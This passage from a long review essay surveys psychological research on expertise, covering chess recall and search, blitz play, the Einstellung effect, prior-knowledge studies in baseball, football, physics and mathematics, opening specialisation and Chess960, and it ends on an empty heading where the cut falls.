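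Chunks may not fully explain masters' advantage in recalling shuffled positions. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments, masters put an average of 1.0 pieces on wrong squares, compared with more than 3 for weaker players, which is evidence against the explanation that masters guess more. But masters also know the empty board better. They know at once that the squares a1 and c2 are a knight's move apart, and could use that to remember two pieces that never stand there in real games. The remaining advantage shows how hard it is to make all of an expert's knowledge useless at once, but its size can't show how much of it comes from chunks, because shuffling the pieces doesn't remove knowledge of the board.

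The method of identifying chunks has also had problems. Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as players put them down, and counted pieces as one chunk if each followed the last within two seconds. These pieces also tended to be related in more ways: they attacked or defended one another, stood side by side, or shared a colour or type. Chase and Simon thought these links reflected chess knowledge.

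Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, repeated the test with 25 rated players and 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two separate attempts. The non-players' chunks had about as many links between neighbouring pieces as the players' chunks did, because people can see that two pieces are white and next to each other without knowing chess. Links of attack and defence, which do depend on chess knowledge, were about twice as common in the players' chunks.

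The players' largest chunk in a game position averaged 4.6 pieces, against 2.6 for non-players. Among the rated players, the size of this chunk correlated with rating at 0.60 for game positions but only 0.15 for random ones. The results support the idea that stronger players see bigger patterns, but earlier researchers had probably counted some ordinary perception as chess chunks.

### Mirrored and rearranged boards

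Randomizing a chess position removes nearly all the familiar relationships between pieces. Milder changes can show which of those relationships matter. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma divided positions into quarters and swapped two of them. Players remembered the untouched quarters well, but they remembered the moved ones even worse than random positions. Players might have ignored the odd-looking quarters, so he also combined quarters from four different games, leaving each in its usual place. Players recalled these positions about as well as real ones.

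Memory therefore depended heavily on familiar groups standing on their familiar squares, and much less on the whole position making sense. But moving a quarter also breaks the attacks and defences that cross its edges. Gobet and Simon's mirror images avoid this problem. Their 25 players saw each position for five seconds, and the table shows the percentage of pieces they replaced correctly. The first column includes positions reflected top to bottom, which swaps the sides of White and Black but leaves each king on its usual wing. Players did about as well on these as on unchanged positions.

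| Players | Normal or reflected top to bottom | Reflected left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| Class A | 34.5 | 27.5 |

Each group recalled about a fifth less when the boards were mirrored left to right, although none of the players seemed to realize that the boards were mirrored. The masters still remembered far more of a mirrored board than of a random one, on which they recalled fewer than four of about 25 pieces. They may have used patterns that occur on both wings, or remembered some relations between pieces without their exact squares.

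Gobet and Charness describe an experiment by McGregor and Howes in which players evaluated positions and later had to recognize them. Class A players relied more on which pieces attacked or defended each other than on where the pieces stood. People may store different things when they judge a position than when they try to memorize it. A player who lost every pattern tied to particular squares would therefore probably keep some useful knowledge of how pieces attack and defend each other.

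### The objection that recall is not playing

Chess players don't normally rebuild positions from memory. In 1998, the psychologists Vicente and Wang called this experimental task "contrived" and argued that existing theories couldn't explain why experts were good at it. A player might remember positions well as a by-product of years of play but choose moves by a quite different process.

Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, answered that players learn patterns to find moves and plans, and that the same patterns also help them recall positions. Similarly, few people practise memorizing sentences, but a fluent reader can repeat a sentence much better than the same words in random order, because knowing the language helps with both reading and recall.

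Stored patterns are a good explanation of why strong players remember positions well, but this doesn't show that the patterns make them choose good moves. A 1994 program that chose moves by pattern recognition alone played weak chess, and Simon and Gobet themselves attributed this to its lack of search. A network that Ruoss and colleagues later trained on billions of scored moves played much better without an explicit search, but it learned from far more examples than any person does.

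In a 2001 experiment that Gobet and Charness describe, players chose a move, as they would in a game, while a camera tracked their eyes. Experts were already more likely than intermediate players to look at the important squares during their first five fixations, the pauses between eye movements, which last about a quarter of a second each. That is too early for much search, so something they recognized must have directed their attention. The experts also chose better moves in less time, though the search that followed may account for most of the difference in move quality.

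### Playing with less time

Recognition takes about a second and search takes minutes, so cutting a player's time should hurt search much more. The resulting loss in playing strength should give an idea of how much search contributes. The player keeps their knowledge but loses much of the opportunity to reason, which is the opposite of what happens when an experiment removes knowledge.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played simultaneously against teams of four to eight strong opponents. They report that his performance was "only slightly lower" than in tournaments, although he had much less time for each move. The drop was about 100 rating points, and by the Elo formula a player that much weaker can expect to score 36 per cent against the stronger one. This is a small drop for someone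 facing several strong players at once, but it would have lost Kasparov first place in the world rankings. His results also varied considerably. When Gobet and Simon added four more matches, his median performance was 2682, and the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points.

Blitz tournaments provide much larger samples. Each player has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move if the game lasts 40 moves. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if fast processes explain much of chess skill, players who do well in blitz should also have high ratings in ordinary chess. In three samples of tournaments, performance with less than 5 per cent of the normal time accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

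The 81 per cent figure describes differences between players, not the share of chess skill that comes from recognition. If playing blitz lowered everyone's strength by exactly 300 points, blitz and normal strength would still correlate perfectly, even though all the players had become much worse. Burns's result shows that the abilities that separate strong players from weak ones are mostly still there at high speed. Some of those abilities may be quick search, since a good player can look at a few moves in seven seconds. Burns also predicted that less time for search would bring players closer together, with a smaller effect at higher levels. The tournament results matched this prediction, and Burns concluded that search was "undoubtedly important".

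Researchers have to judge the quality of the moves to find how much worse players become in fast games. In 1988, Calderwood and colleagues had two grandmasters rate moves from fast and normal games, and found little loss of quality in the fast games. But the ratings also failed to distinguish masters from much weaker Class B players in normal games, so they were probably too crude to detect a loss.

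Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to compare how often top grandmasters blundered in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players averaged less than 30 seconds per move. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A move generally counted as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. In Monaco they also played "blindfold" games, at about the fast speed but without seeing the position, and made 7.63 blunders per thousand moves, which was not reliably different from the rate in the fast games.

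Chabris and Hearst considered the effect of speed substantial and thought that earlier researchers had underestimated the importance of search. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. With less than a sixth of the time, the players made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, or fewer than two extra per thousand moves. Gobet argued that the increase should have been much greater if search were the main source of their skill.

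In a game where each side makes 40 moves, these figures work out to about one blunder by a grandmaster in every five slow games, and one in every three or four fast games. Grandmasters play noticeably worse when rushed, but they still play very well. Gobet points out that an accumulation of small errors often decides top games, and a count of blunders leaves these out. He also notes that nobody had comparable figures for weaker players. Such figures would make it possible to say whether rushing a grandmaster is equivalent to taking away 50 rating points or 300.

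Gobet's argument has a weakness of its own, because extra time adds so little depth to a search. For a player who considers three candidate moves at each turn, having a sixth of the time reduces the depth by only

log 6 / log 3 ≈ 1.6 turns

With a sixth of the time, a player who considers all 35 legal moves at each turn looks ahead only about half a turn less. Even someone who relied entirely on search might therefore blunder only a little more often. The Monaco games show that grandmasters keep most of their accuracy when they have to hurry, but the games can't show how much they would keep without searching at all.

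A more direct method is to compare the first move a player thinks of with the move they choose after deliberating. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this with tactical problems in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, using a chess program to score the moves. Players at both skill levels chose better moves after deliberating than they had first preferred, on easy and hard problems alike. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presented the study as evidence against the popular idea that experts do better when they trust their first impression.

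This comparison holds the player and the position constant, which the tournament studies can't do. It shows that experts gain from thinking even when their stored patterns have already suggested a good move. But the problems were tactical, with a clear best move, and calculation should help most in such positions. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared tactical positions with strategic ones, which require a long-term plan. Weaker players had more trouble with the tactical positions, especially under time pressure. The average gain from deliberation therefore depends partly on which positions the experimenter chooses.

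Stored patterns also guide the search during those extra minutes, so the improvement can't all be credited to general reasoning.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

If stored patterns direct the search, they should sometimes direct it to the wrong place. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water with jugs. People first solved five problems by the same long method. Over 80 per cent of them kept using it on two more problems that had a much shorter solution. The next problem could be solved only by the short method, and 64 per cent failed it, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not practised the long method.

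Luchins's subjects had only a few minutes' experience. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested whether the same thing happens to people with years of it. They showed strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shortest win, with no time limit. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a sequence that every serious player learns early, in which a queen sacrifice makes the opponent's own pieces hem in the king and a knight then gives mate. The other was less familiar and took only three moves.

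All six grandmasters found the shorter, three-move mate, but only three of the six International Masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. Those who failed then saw almost the same position, with one bishop on a different square so that the familiar smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the three-move mate this time, so only the familiar solution had stopped them before.

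To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the altered position, which had no smothered mate to distract them. They then repeated the test with new players and four more ordinary positions, asking for the best move. In the table, only the experts were given positions that contained the familiar solution. The groups in each row are about three standard deviations apart in rating, or 600 Elo points.

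| Groups compared | Mate problem: experts | Mate problem: weaker players | Other problems: experts | Other problems: weaker players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters and Class A players | 50% | 63% | 92% | 91% |
| Masters and Class B players | 18% | 13% | 69% | 66% |
| Candidate masters and Class C players | 0% | 0% | 35% | 47% |

In the second experiment, the top group of experts also included grandmasters. A familiar but inferior solution lowered the experts' performance to about the level of players against whom they would normally score 97 per cent. Each group in the table had only six to 12 players, so the individual percentages are rough. Bilalić and colleagues chose positions that would mislead experts, so their results don't show how often patterns do so in ordinary games.

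All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who missed the shorter mate gave up after about eight or nine seconds, and those who found it took about seven to ten, so the difference lay in what came to mind during the search. A group of 12 other strong players underestimated the effect, predicting that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, when none did.

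Knowing less did not help players find the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to several players below candidate master, and all of them missed it. The grandmasters knew the most and were the least affected. In the other problems, the top group saw the best move immediately half of the time, before the supposedly more familiar one. In the three problems where anyone saw the best move immediately, the top-group players who didn't see it at first still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for the candidate masters. Removing one misleading pattern from the board helped the experts a great deal, but players who knew fewer patterns did worse in general.

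A last experiment used 12 players who specialized in a particular opening. In the first position, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as the players all knew. The third position kept the bishop there but also moved a knight, which made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most of those who failed had considered it but rejected it because they were still judging it by the bishop's position. The four grandmasters were dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they looked at the plan again more closely and noticed that the knight's new square made it work.

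## Comparisons of people who know a subject with people who do not

Strong chess players have practised more than weak ones, and they may also reason better. Researchers can separate knowledge from reasoning ability by sorting people on both, then comparing people who reason well but don't know a subject with people who reason less well but do know it.

### Baseball and reading ability

In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), Recht and Leslie compared pupils who knew a lot about baseball with pupils who knew little. All 624 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils at a middle school took a multiple-choice test about the game. Teachers read the questions aloud so that weak readers wouldn't lose marks for their reading. Recht and Leslie then formed four groups of 16, one for each combination of good or weak reading comprehension and good or weak knowledge of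 baseball. "Good" meant above the 70th percentile and "weak" meant below the 30th.

Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it in words. The examiner then chatted with the pupil about school to disrupt short-term memory before asking for a summary of the whole passage. Finally, the pupil sorted 22 sentences by importance, and Recht and Leslie compared the pupil's choices with those of semiprofessional players. The table shows the average scores.

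| Pupils | Correct moves with figures (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Ideas in summary (of 197) | Agreement with players (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 | 7.6 |
| Weak readers who knew baseball | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 | 7.6 |
| Good readers who did not | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 | 6.4 |
| Weak readers who did not | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 | 6.3 |

Weak readers who knew baseball retold about two thirds more of the passage than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie reported no significant effect of reading ability across eight measures tested together. For the retelling alone, however, their published averages and variance give F(1, 60) = 7.2 for reading ability, a difference that chance would produce in only about one study in a hundred. Reading ability added about 19 ideas to the retelling, and knowledge of baseball added about 64. According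 to Seidenberg Reading's *Some context on context* (2020), people who cite the study often know only a simplified, second-hand version.

Among pupils who didn't know baseball, good readers retold 20 more ideas than weak readers, compared with 18 more among pupils who did. If general ability could make up for missing knowledge, the advantage should have been clearly larger among pupils who didn't know the game. Recht and Leslie's groups were so small that they could have missed a moderate difference in that advantage, but there is no sign that good readers used reasoning to make up for not knowing baseball. Much of what they lacked was contingent knowledge, since nobody can deduce the rules of baseball from an account of one half inning.

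The task was also fairly easy for the weak readers. The passage was at about a fifth-grade level, the examiner helped with unfamiliar words, and Recht and Leslie had excluded weak readers with very poor vocabularies. A harder text would probably have made reading ability matter more.

### Football knowledge and aptitude

Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, made a similar comparison with 576 German children in the third, fifth and seventh grades. They counted children as football experts if they got at least eight of 13 quiz questions right, and also divided the children by their scores on a test of verbal aptitude. The children then heard and read a story about a boy's important match. The story left out some information that they had to infer, and it contained contradictions, such as calling the boy fast and later slow.

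Among the fifth graders, low-aptitude children who knew football drew an average of 2.49 out of three inferences correctly, while high-aptitude children who didn't know it averaged 1.36. This result is more informative than the baseball result because drawing an inference is a form of reasoning, and the aptitude test included verbal reasoning. The children who knew football reasoned better about the match because they had the facts they needed.

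Spotting the contradictions depended less on knowledge of football, since anyone can tell that a player can't be both fast and slow. Aptitude did matter for this task in the seventh grade. High-aptitude football experts spotted an average of 1.50 of the three contradictions, compared with 1.11 for low-aptitude experts.

In a second experiment with 185 children, knowledge usually explained more than 25 per cent of the variation in scores, while aptitude typically explained 1 to 3 per cent. The experts recalled much more of the story but did no better than novices at picking out its original sentences from similar ones. The novices had apparently taken in more than they could recall without help.

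Other studies have found a larger role for general ability. Schneider and colleagues mention one in which fifth graders read a harder passage about robots, and the more able children did clearly better. In Schneider and Bjorklund's *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, children had to sort and remember items related to football. High-IQ children recalled more than low-IQ children whether or not they knew the game, and low-IQ experts recalled only as much as high-IQ novices.

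Schneider and colleagues suggest that general ability matters more when the task is harder and people know less about it. An engineer without any structural knowledge would be in that position. The football and baseball studies may therefore underestimate how much an able person could do after losing expert knowledge. The studies also tested only whether children understood and remembered a text, which doesn't show whether they could do something like coach a team.

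### How physicists and students see the same problem

Solving physics problems is closer to expert work. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working them out.

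The undergraduates sorted the problems mostly by what they described. All eight grouped two problems about rotating discs together, and seven did the same with two about blocks on a slope. The PhD students sorted by the law that governed the solution, such as conservation of energy, even when the problems looked quite different. They also took longer, 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30, so they were doing more than quickly retrieving an answer.

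In another part of the study, two physicists and two students thought aloud about how they would approach a set of problems. In one, a block of mass M falls from a height X onto a spring, and the solver has to find how far the spring compresses at most. According to Chi and colleagues' reconstruction, one student thought of gravity, which pulls on the block with a force Mg, and then of the spring, which pushes back with a force kx when compressed by a distance x (k is the spring's stiffness). Since both formulas gave a force, the student set them equal:

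Mg = kx, so x = Mg/k

The algebra is correct, but this is the point where the spring's push balances the block's weight. The block is moving fastest there and continues downwards.

One of the physicists thought of energy after reading only that a block was dropped from a height. The physicist then looked for a "before" and an "after". The block is at rest when it is released and again, for an instant, at its lowest point, so the energy it has lost by falling must all be in the spring:

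Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

Suppose the block has a mass of 1 kilogram and starts 40 centimetres above a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. If g is 10 metres per second squared, the student's equation gives a compression of 1 centimetre and the physicist's gives 10 centimetres. With the physicist's answer, the block falls 0.5 metres in total and loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 joules of potential energy, which equals the ½ × 1,000 × 0.1² = 5 joules stored in the spring.

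The student and the physicist interpreted the same problem differently. The student saw it as a problem about two forces, and better algebra would have sped up the work without correcting the answer. The physicist saw it as a problem about a change between two moments, so the motion in between was irrelevant.

One student who failed to apply the law of energy conservation had earned an A in mechanics, so they probably knew the law but had more trouble knowing when to use it. When Chi and colleagues asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could about problems with a sloping plane, the experts named laws and the conditions for applying them. The novices mainly listed things to find, such as the angle, the mass and the friction. An expert who forgot these conditions could therefore lose much of their ability while still being able to recite every law.

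Someone who knows Newton's laws and calculus can derive this particular knowledge, though, by working out the block's motion on the spring, seeing that it is still moving after 1 centimetre, and eventually arriving at 10. A strong reasoner with enough time could correct the student's mistake, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

The later parts of the study by Chi and colleagues involved only a few people, and others have questioned its conclusions. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011), in *Choosing the right solution approach*, point out that novices may know the types of problem but not picture a new one in enough detail to recognize its type. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave three introductory classes a sorting task that included some of the original problems, and their findings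 contrasted with those of Chi and colleagues. The division between experts who see principles and novices who see objects is probably less sharp than the original study suggested.

### Mathematicians and scrambled mathematics

Mathematics seems to depend on reasoning more than any other field, since its results follow from axioms. Meier, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical expertise*, tested whether mathematicians also rely on stored knowledge, as chess players do. They compared 115 people who had at least a bachelor's degree in mathematics with 109 equally educated people from fields such as law and history. Both groups had 20 seconds to memorize mathematical material, shown either in its proper order or scrambled.

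The numerical material included three rows of Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, and a series that followed the rule n² + 2. It also included a multiplication table in which each product was replaced by its remainder after division by seven. The results table shows the average number of items each group recalled.

| Material | In order: mathematicians | In order: others | Scrambled: mathematicians | Scrambled: others |
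|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's triangle (24 numbers) | 17.1 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Number series (15 numbers) | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Multiplication table (36 numbers) | 24.7 | 19.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Theorem and proof (36 words) | 12.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

Scrambling removed about 85 per cent of the mathematicians' advantage on the numerical items and about two thirds of it on the proof. That is close to the result for chess players, who lost four fifths of their advantage on random boards. The results for drawings were less clear. Mathematicians remembered both scrambled and unscrambled graphs better, and almost everyone got full marks on an orderly arrangement of triangles.

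The number series can be derived in principle, but it is hard to derive in the time available. Anyone who spots the rule can write out all 15 numbers without remembering them, yet the mathematicians averaged fewer than six.

Meier and colleagues also tested creativity. The mathematicians scored 1.6 standard deviations higher on mathematical tasks, such as finding as many solutions as possible to a problem, but no higher on general ones, such as thinking of unusual uses for a tin can. Some of the mathematical tasks led people to repeat one method and then required another. The mathematicians were better at switching, much as grandmasters were better than weaker experts at noticing alternatives to a familiar checkmate.

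These differences may not all come from knowledge. The mathematicians scored about one standard deviation higher on a test of mentally rotating cubes, although the groups had similar verbal scores. Finding the rule in a series of numbers is a standard test of fluid ability, so good reasoners might do better on the orderly material even without much mathematics, and scrambling it would remove that advantage too. The study is good evidence that mathematicians don't simply have better memories, but it can't show whether they recognized the patterns or worked them out. It also didn't test whether participants could prove something new.

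### Does knowing more help people learn more?

Someone who lost their knowledge of a field might also find it harder to learn the field again. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 493 studies with about 126,000 participants to examine how knowledge affects later learning. What people knew before a period of learning correlated at 0.53 with what they knew after it, so people who knew more than others beforehand mostly still did afterwards.

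Researchers had often taken such correlations as evidence that knowledge helps people learn. Simonsmeier and colleagues point out that this is a mistake. If nobody learned anything, everyone would keep the same rank and the correlation would be very high. To measure learning itself, they used the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

gain = (later score − earlier score) / (maximum score − earlier score)

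Normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieves, so someone who goes from 80 to 90 per cent has a gain of 0.5, as does someone who goes from 0 to 50. The average correlation between prior knowledge and this gain was −0.06, which was not reliably different from zero. The average correlation between prior knowledge and the simple difference between scores before and after learning was −0.26, partly because people who start with high scores have less room to improve.

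Results vary widely around the average. Simonsmeier and colleagues calculated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. They suggest that knowledge can help, for example by directing attention and grouping new information into chunks, but can also hinder, for example through misconceptions or habits like those that misled the chess players. These effects may often cancel out.

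Their other explanation is that learners need a certain minimum of knowledge, and that knowledge beyond it makes little difference. A child has to understand whole numbers before learning fractions, but being slightly faster at mental arithmetic may not help. Teachers rarely teach fractions to children who can't count, so most studies would include only people above the minimum. Removing a whole field of knowledge could put someone below the minimum, and an average from ordinary learners is a poor guide to how that person would perform.

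Most of these learners had lessons or texts to learn from, which someone rederiving a field would not have. Prior knowledge was more positively related to gains when the teaching was more demanding. Rederiving a field is more demanding than any lesson, so what a person still knows may matter a great deal when doing it.

### Groups that select themselves

Recht and Leslie's study compared pupils who already knew baseball with pupils who didn't, so the groups could differ in other ways. The groups who knew the game contained 22 boys and 10 girls, and the other groups contained 10 boys and 22 girls. The pupils who knew baseball may also have cared more about the story. Schneider and Bjorklund found that interest in football was associated with expertise but didn't account for differences in memory, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Even so, experts may have some unknown characteristic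 that helped them acquire their knowledge and also helps them learn more, as The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) notes about similar research on cooking and football.

General intelligence doesn't seem to explain much of the correlation between earlier and later knowledge. In the 45 studies where Simonsmeier and colleagues could control for intelligence, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.48.

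Researchers can also teach people the knowledge as part of an experiment. Simonsmeier and colleagues found nine trials that randomly assigned some learners to receive extra knowledge before a lesson. The correlation between receiving it and knowledge after the lesson was 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.61, so at least part of the effect is causal. *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge* describes a longer experiment, in which participants trained for three days in one of two subjects, assigned at random, and then studied new texts in both.

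Random assignment solves the problem of self-selection, but only for small amounts of knowledge. The extra teaching in the nine trials lasted between five minutes and three hours. The mathematicians in Meier and colleagues' study reported spending an average of about 14,600 hours on mathematics.

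## Experts given problems outside their specialty

A specialty takes thousands of hours to learn, so researchers cannot teach one in an experiment. They can instead find out what it contributes to an expert's performance by giving the expert a problem from a neighbouring specialty. A neurosurgeon who has to treat a sick child is no less intelligent or practised at making decisions, but lacks much of the knowledge the case requires. Experts may outperform novices because they are more able or more motivated, but that cannot explain a drop in the same expert's performance from one problem to the next.

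Giving experts problems outside their specialty is the closest that research on people comes to removing their knowledge while leaving their reasoning ability unchanged, but it removes only part of that knowledge. A neurosurgeon, for example, still remembers some paediatrics from medical school. How much an expert loses therefore depends partly on how far the new problem is from their specialty.

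### Chess players in unfamiliar openings

Strong chess players specialize in particular openings, the first phase of the game. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed more than 120 million games by almost a million players. Experts tended to repeat the same openings, while beginners tried more of them. Two players can therefore have the same rating but know quite different positions well.

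Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, compared chess players of similar strength who specialized in different openings. The players had to recall some positions and solve problems in others. According to Gobet, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *No level up!*, the players ranged from candidate masters to grandmasters, and each specialized in one of two openings. The positions came from both openings, except for some neutral ones that were difficult to trace to any particular opening.

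Positions from each opening were thus more familiar to one group than to the other. All the players but one did best on positions from their own opening. A difference in difficulty between the openings would not explain this, because both groups would have done worse on the harder positions. On average, players performed about one standard deviation better inside their specialty than outside it, in both recall and problem solving. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, conclude that a grandmaster would play only like a master outside the specialty.

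One standard deviation is about 200 Elo points. If the loss in these tests carried over fully to games, a player in an unfamiliar opening would score only 24 per cent against an equally rated specialist in it. But against someone rated 1500, the average on the scale Chassy and Gobet use, a master who dropped from 2300 to 2100 would see their expected score fall only from 99 to 97 per cent.

Not knowing one opening is therefore a serious handicap against an equal but hardly matters against an average player. The remaining 2100 points cannot be credited to general reasoning, because the master still knows other openings, endgames and tactics, and an unfamiliar opening still produces familiar features such as castled kings and pawn chains. Bilalić and colleagues measured the effect of lacking one part of a chess player's knowledge, and their result cannot be scaled up to estimate the effect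 of lacking all of it.

Players may also have chosen openings that suited the way they think, so some of the advantage could come from that fit rather than from knowledge. This is hard to rule out, but Chowdhary and colleagues found that players often can't tell which openings bring them the most success, which suggests they aren't very good at choosing.

The players also looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives inside their specialty than outside it. A player who considers more moves at each turn can't look as far ahead with the same effort.

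The change in search is good evidence that experts' reasoning depends on stored knowledge. If knowledge only supplied facts for a general method of reasoning, the players should have searched both kinds of position in much the same way and made more mistakes on the unfamiliar ones.

Bilalić and colleagues concluded from a chess experiment that researchers are unlikely to find general problem-solving strategies to teach future experts. One experiment in chess is a narrow basis for such a broad claim, and studies of scientists have led to a different conclusion.

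### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, is a chess variant that makes players' opening knowledge useless. The former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed it in 1996 because he thought memorization was damaging the game. The pawns start in their usual places, but the organizers shuffle the pieces behind them. The bishops must stand on squares of different colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's arrangement must mirror White's (Barthelemy, 2025, *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*).

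There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops. That leaves six squares for the queen and then ten ways to put two knights on the remaining five. The last three squares have to hold a rook, the king and a rook, in that order, so the number of starting positions is

16 × 6 × 10 = 960

According to Barthelemy, the first 15 to 20 moves in top-level chess often follow lines that players have already analysed extensively. Chassy and Gobet estimated that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known openings, noted which player departed from it first, and assumed that this player had known every move up to that point. Stronger players followed the known openings for longer. The estimate is rough because it also assumes a certain number of alternatives at each turn, and because a good player can sometimes work out a standard move without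 having memorized it.

Chassy and Gobet call opening knowledge "compiled search" because players learn the results of other people's analysis. In Chess960, players have to do that analysis themselves during the game.

If shuffled positions were simply harder to play, however, worse play wouldn't show how much the missing knowledge mattered. Barthelemy used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how difficult it is to pick the best move at each turn. If Δ is the difference in value between the best move and the second best, the difficulty is

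S = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ₀ is a tenth of a pawn, roughly the smallest difference a grandmaster can reliably notice. If the two moves are equally good, S is 1 bit, the information in one coin toss. If the best move is better by three tenths of a pawn, S is 0.07 bits. Barthelemy added up the values for each side's first ten moves. The totals ranged from 2.6 bits for the easiest starting position to 17.2 for the hardest, with an average of about 9.7. The standard starting position was close to the average, so ordinary chess doesn't seem to have an unusually easy opening. If players do worse in Chess960, most of the difference should come from what they don't know.

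Barthelemy analysed positions rather than people's results. Ruoss and colleagues measured a loss in performance, but in a computer program. A smaller version of their search-free network, trained on ordinary chess, played online. Its rating was 2054 in blitz and 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. A player rated 515 points below an opponent can expect to score about 5 per cent. The two ratings come from different games, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap probably also overstates what a strong human player would lose, because a person can look ahead in an unfamiliar position and this network couldn't.

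Tournament rankings wouldn't show how much worse humans play in Chess960, because none of the players can use their opening knowledge. As with fast chess, researchers would have to score the moves themselves.

### A taste experiment designed by outsiders

Scientists often have to work on problems that nobody has solved before, so they may rely less on recognizing familiar ones. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, asked 19 people to think aloud while they designed a study for the manufacturer of Coca-Cola, which had received complaints about the taste and wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink cola.

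Four of the participants had spent at least ten years designing experiments in sensory psychology, the field that studies taste. Three had spent as long doing so in other areas of psychology. The study also included three graduate students and nine undergraduates. The table shows each group's averages. The last column shows how often people imagined the experiment taking place and interrupted themselves to apply a rule of good design.

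| Group | Minutes spent | Designs proposed | Interrupted run-throughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory psychologists | 14 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Experts from other areas | 13 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Graduate students | 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Undergraduates | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The experts from other areas did the task in much the same order as the sensory psychologists. They worked out what the problem was, chose a type of experiment, filled in the details and checked for possible sources of error. Schraagen couldn't distinguish the undergraduates' order from a random one. Many of the undergraduates thought of the "Pepsi challenge", a television advertisement about which cola people prefer, although the manufacturer wanted to know what people taste.

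The sensory psychologists rarely needed to run through a procedure in their heads because they remembered standard ones. The undergraduates rarely did so either, probably because they knew too few design rules to notice what might go wrong. The experts from other areas imagined carrying out a procedure to make up for not remembering a standard one.

One expert pictured a volunteer taking two drinks in a row and realized that the first might affect the taste of the second. The expert considered having the volunteer eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between, but left the choice open for lack of expertise in that area. Anyone who knows that one measurement shouldn't disturb the next can work out that a remedy is needed, but to find out which remedy works, somebody has to test them or look up the answer.

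The outsiders also missed possibilities beyond the question the manufacturer had asked. Before starting on a design, the sensory psychologists made an average of 10.5 remarks about the problem itself, compared with 5.7 for the experts from other areas. Two of the sensory psychologists listed possible causes unrelated to the recipe, such as detergent left in the bottles or a higher price. If one of these was the cause, even a perfectly designed tasting study would have wasted money.

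Schraagen (1993), in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, concluded that experts who lack the relevant knowledge keep the form of their reasoning while its content suffers. Their experimental designs were considerably worse than the specialists'. According to Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, other specialists had rated the designs, and the outsiders' designs seemed logical but were unlikely to work for practical reasons. Because the reasoning looks sound, someone without specialist knowledge may be unable to recognize the faults in their own work.

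### Which research skills carried over

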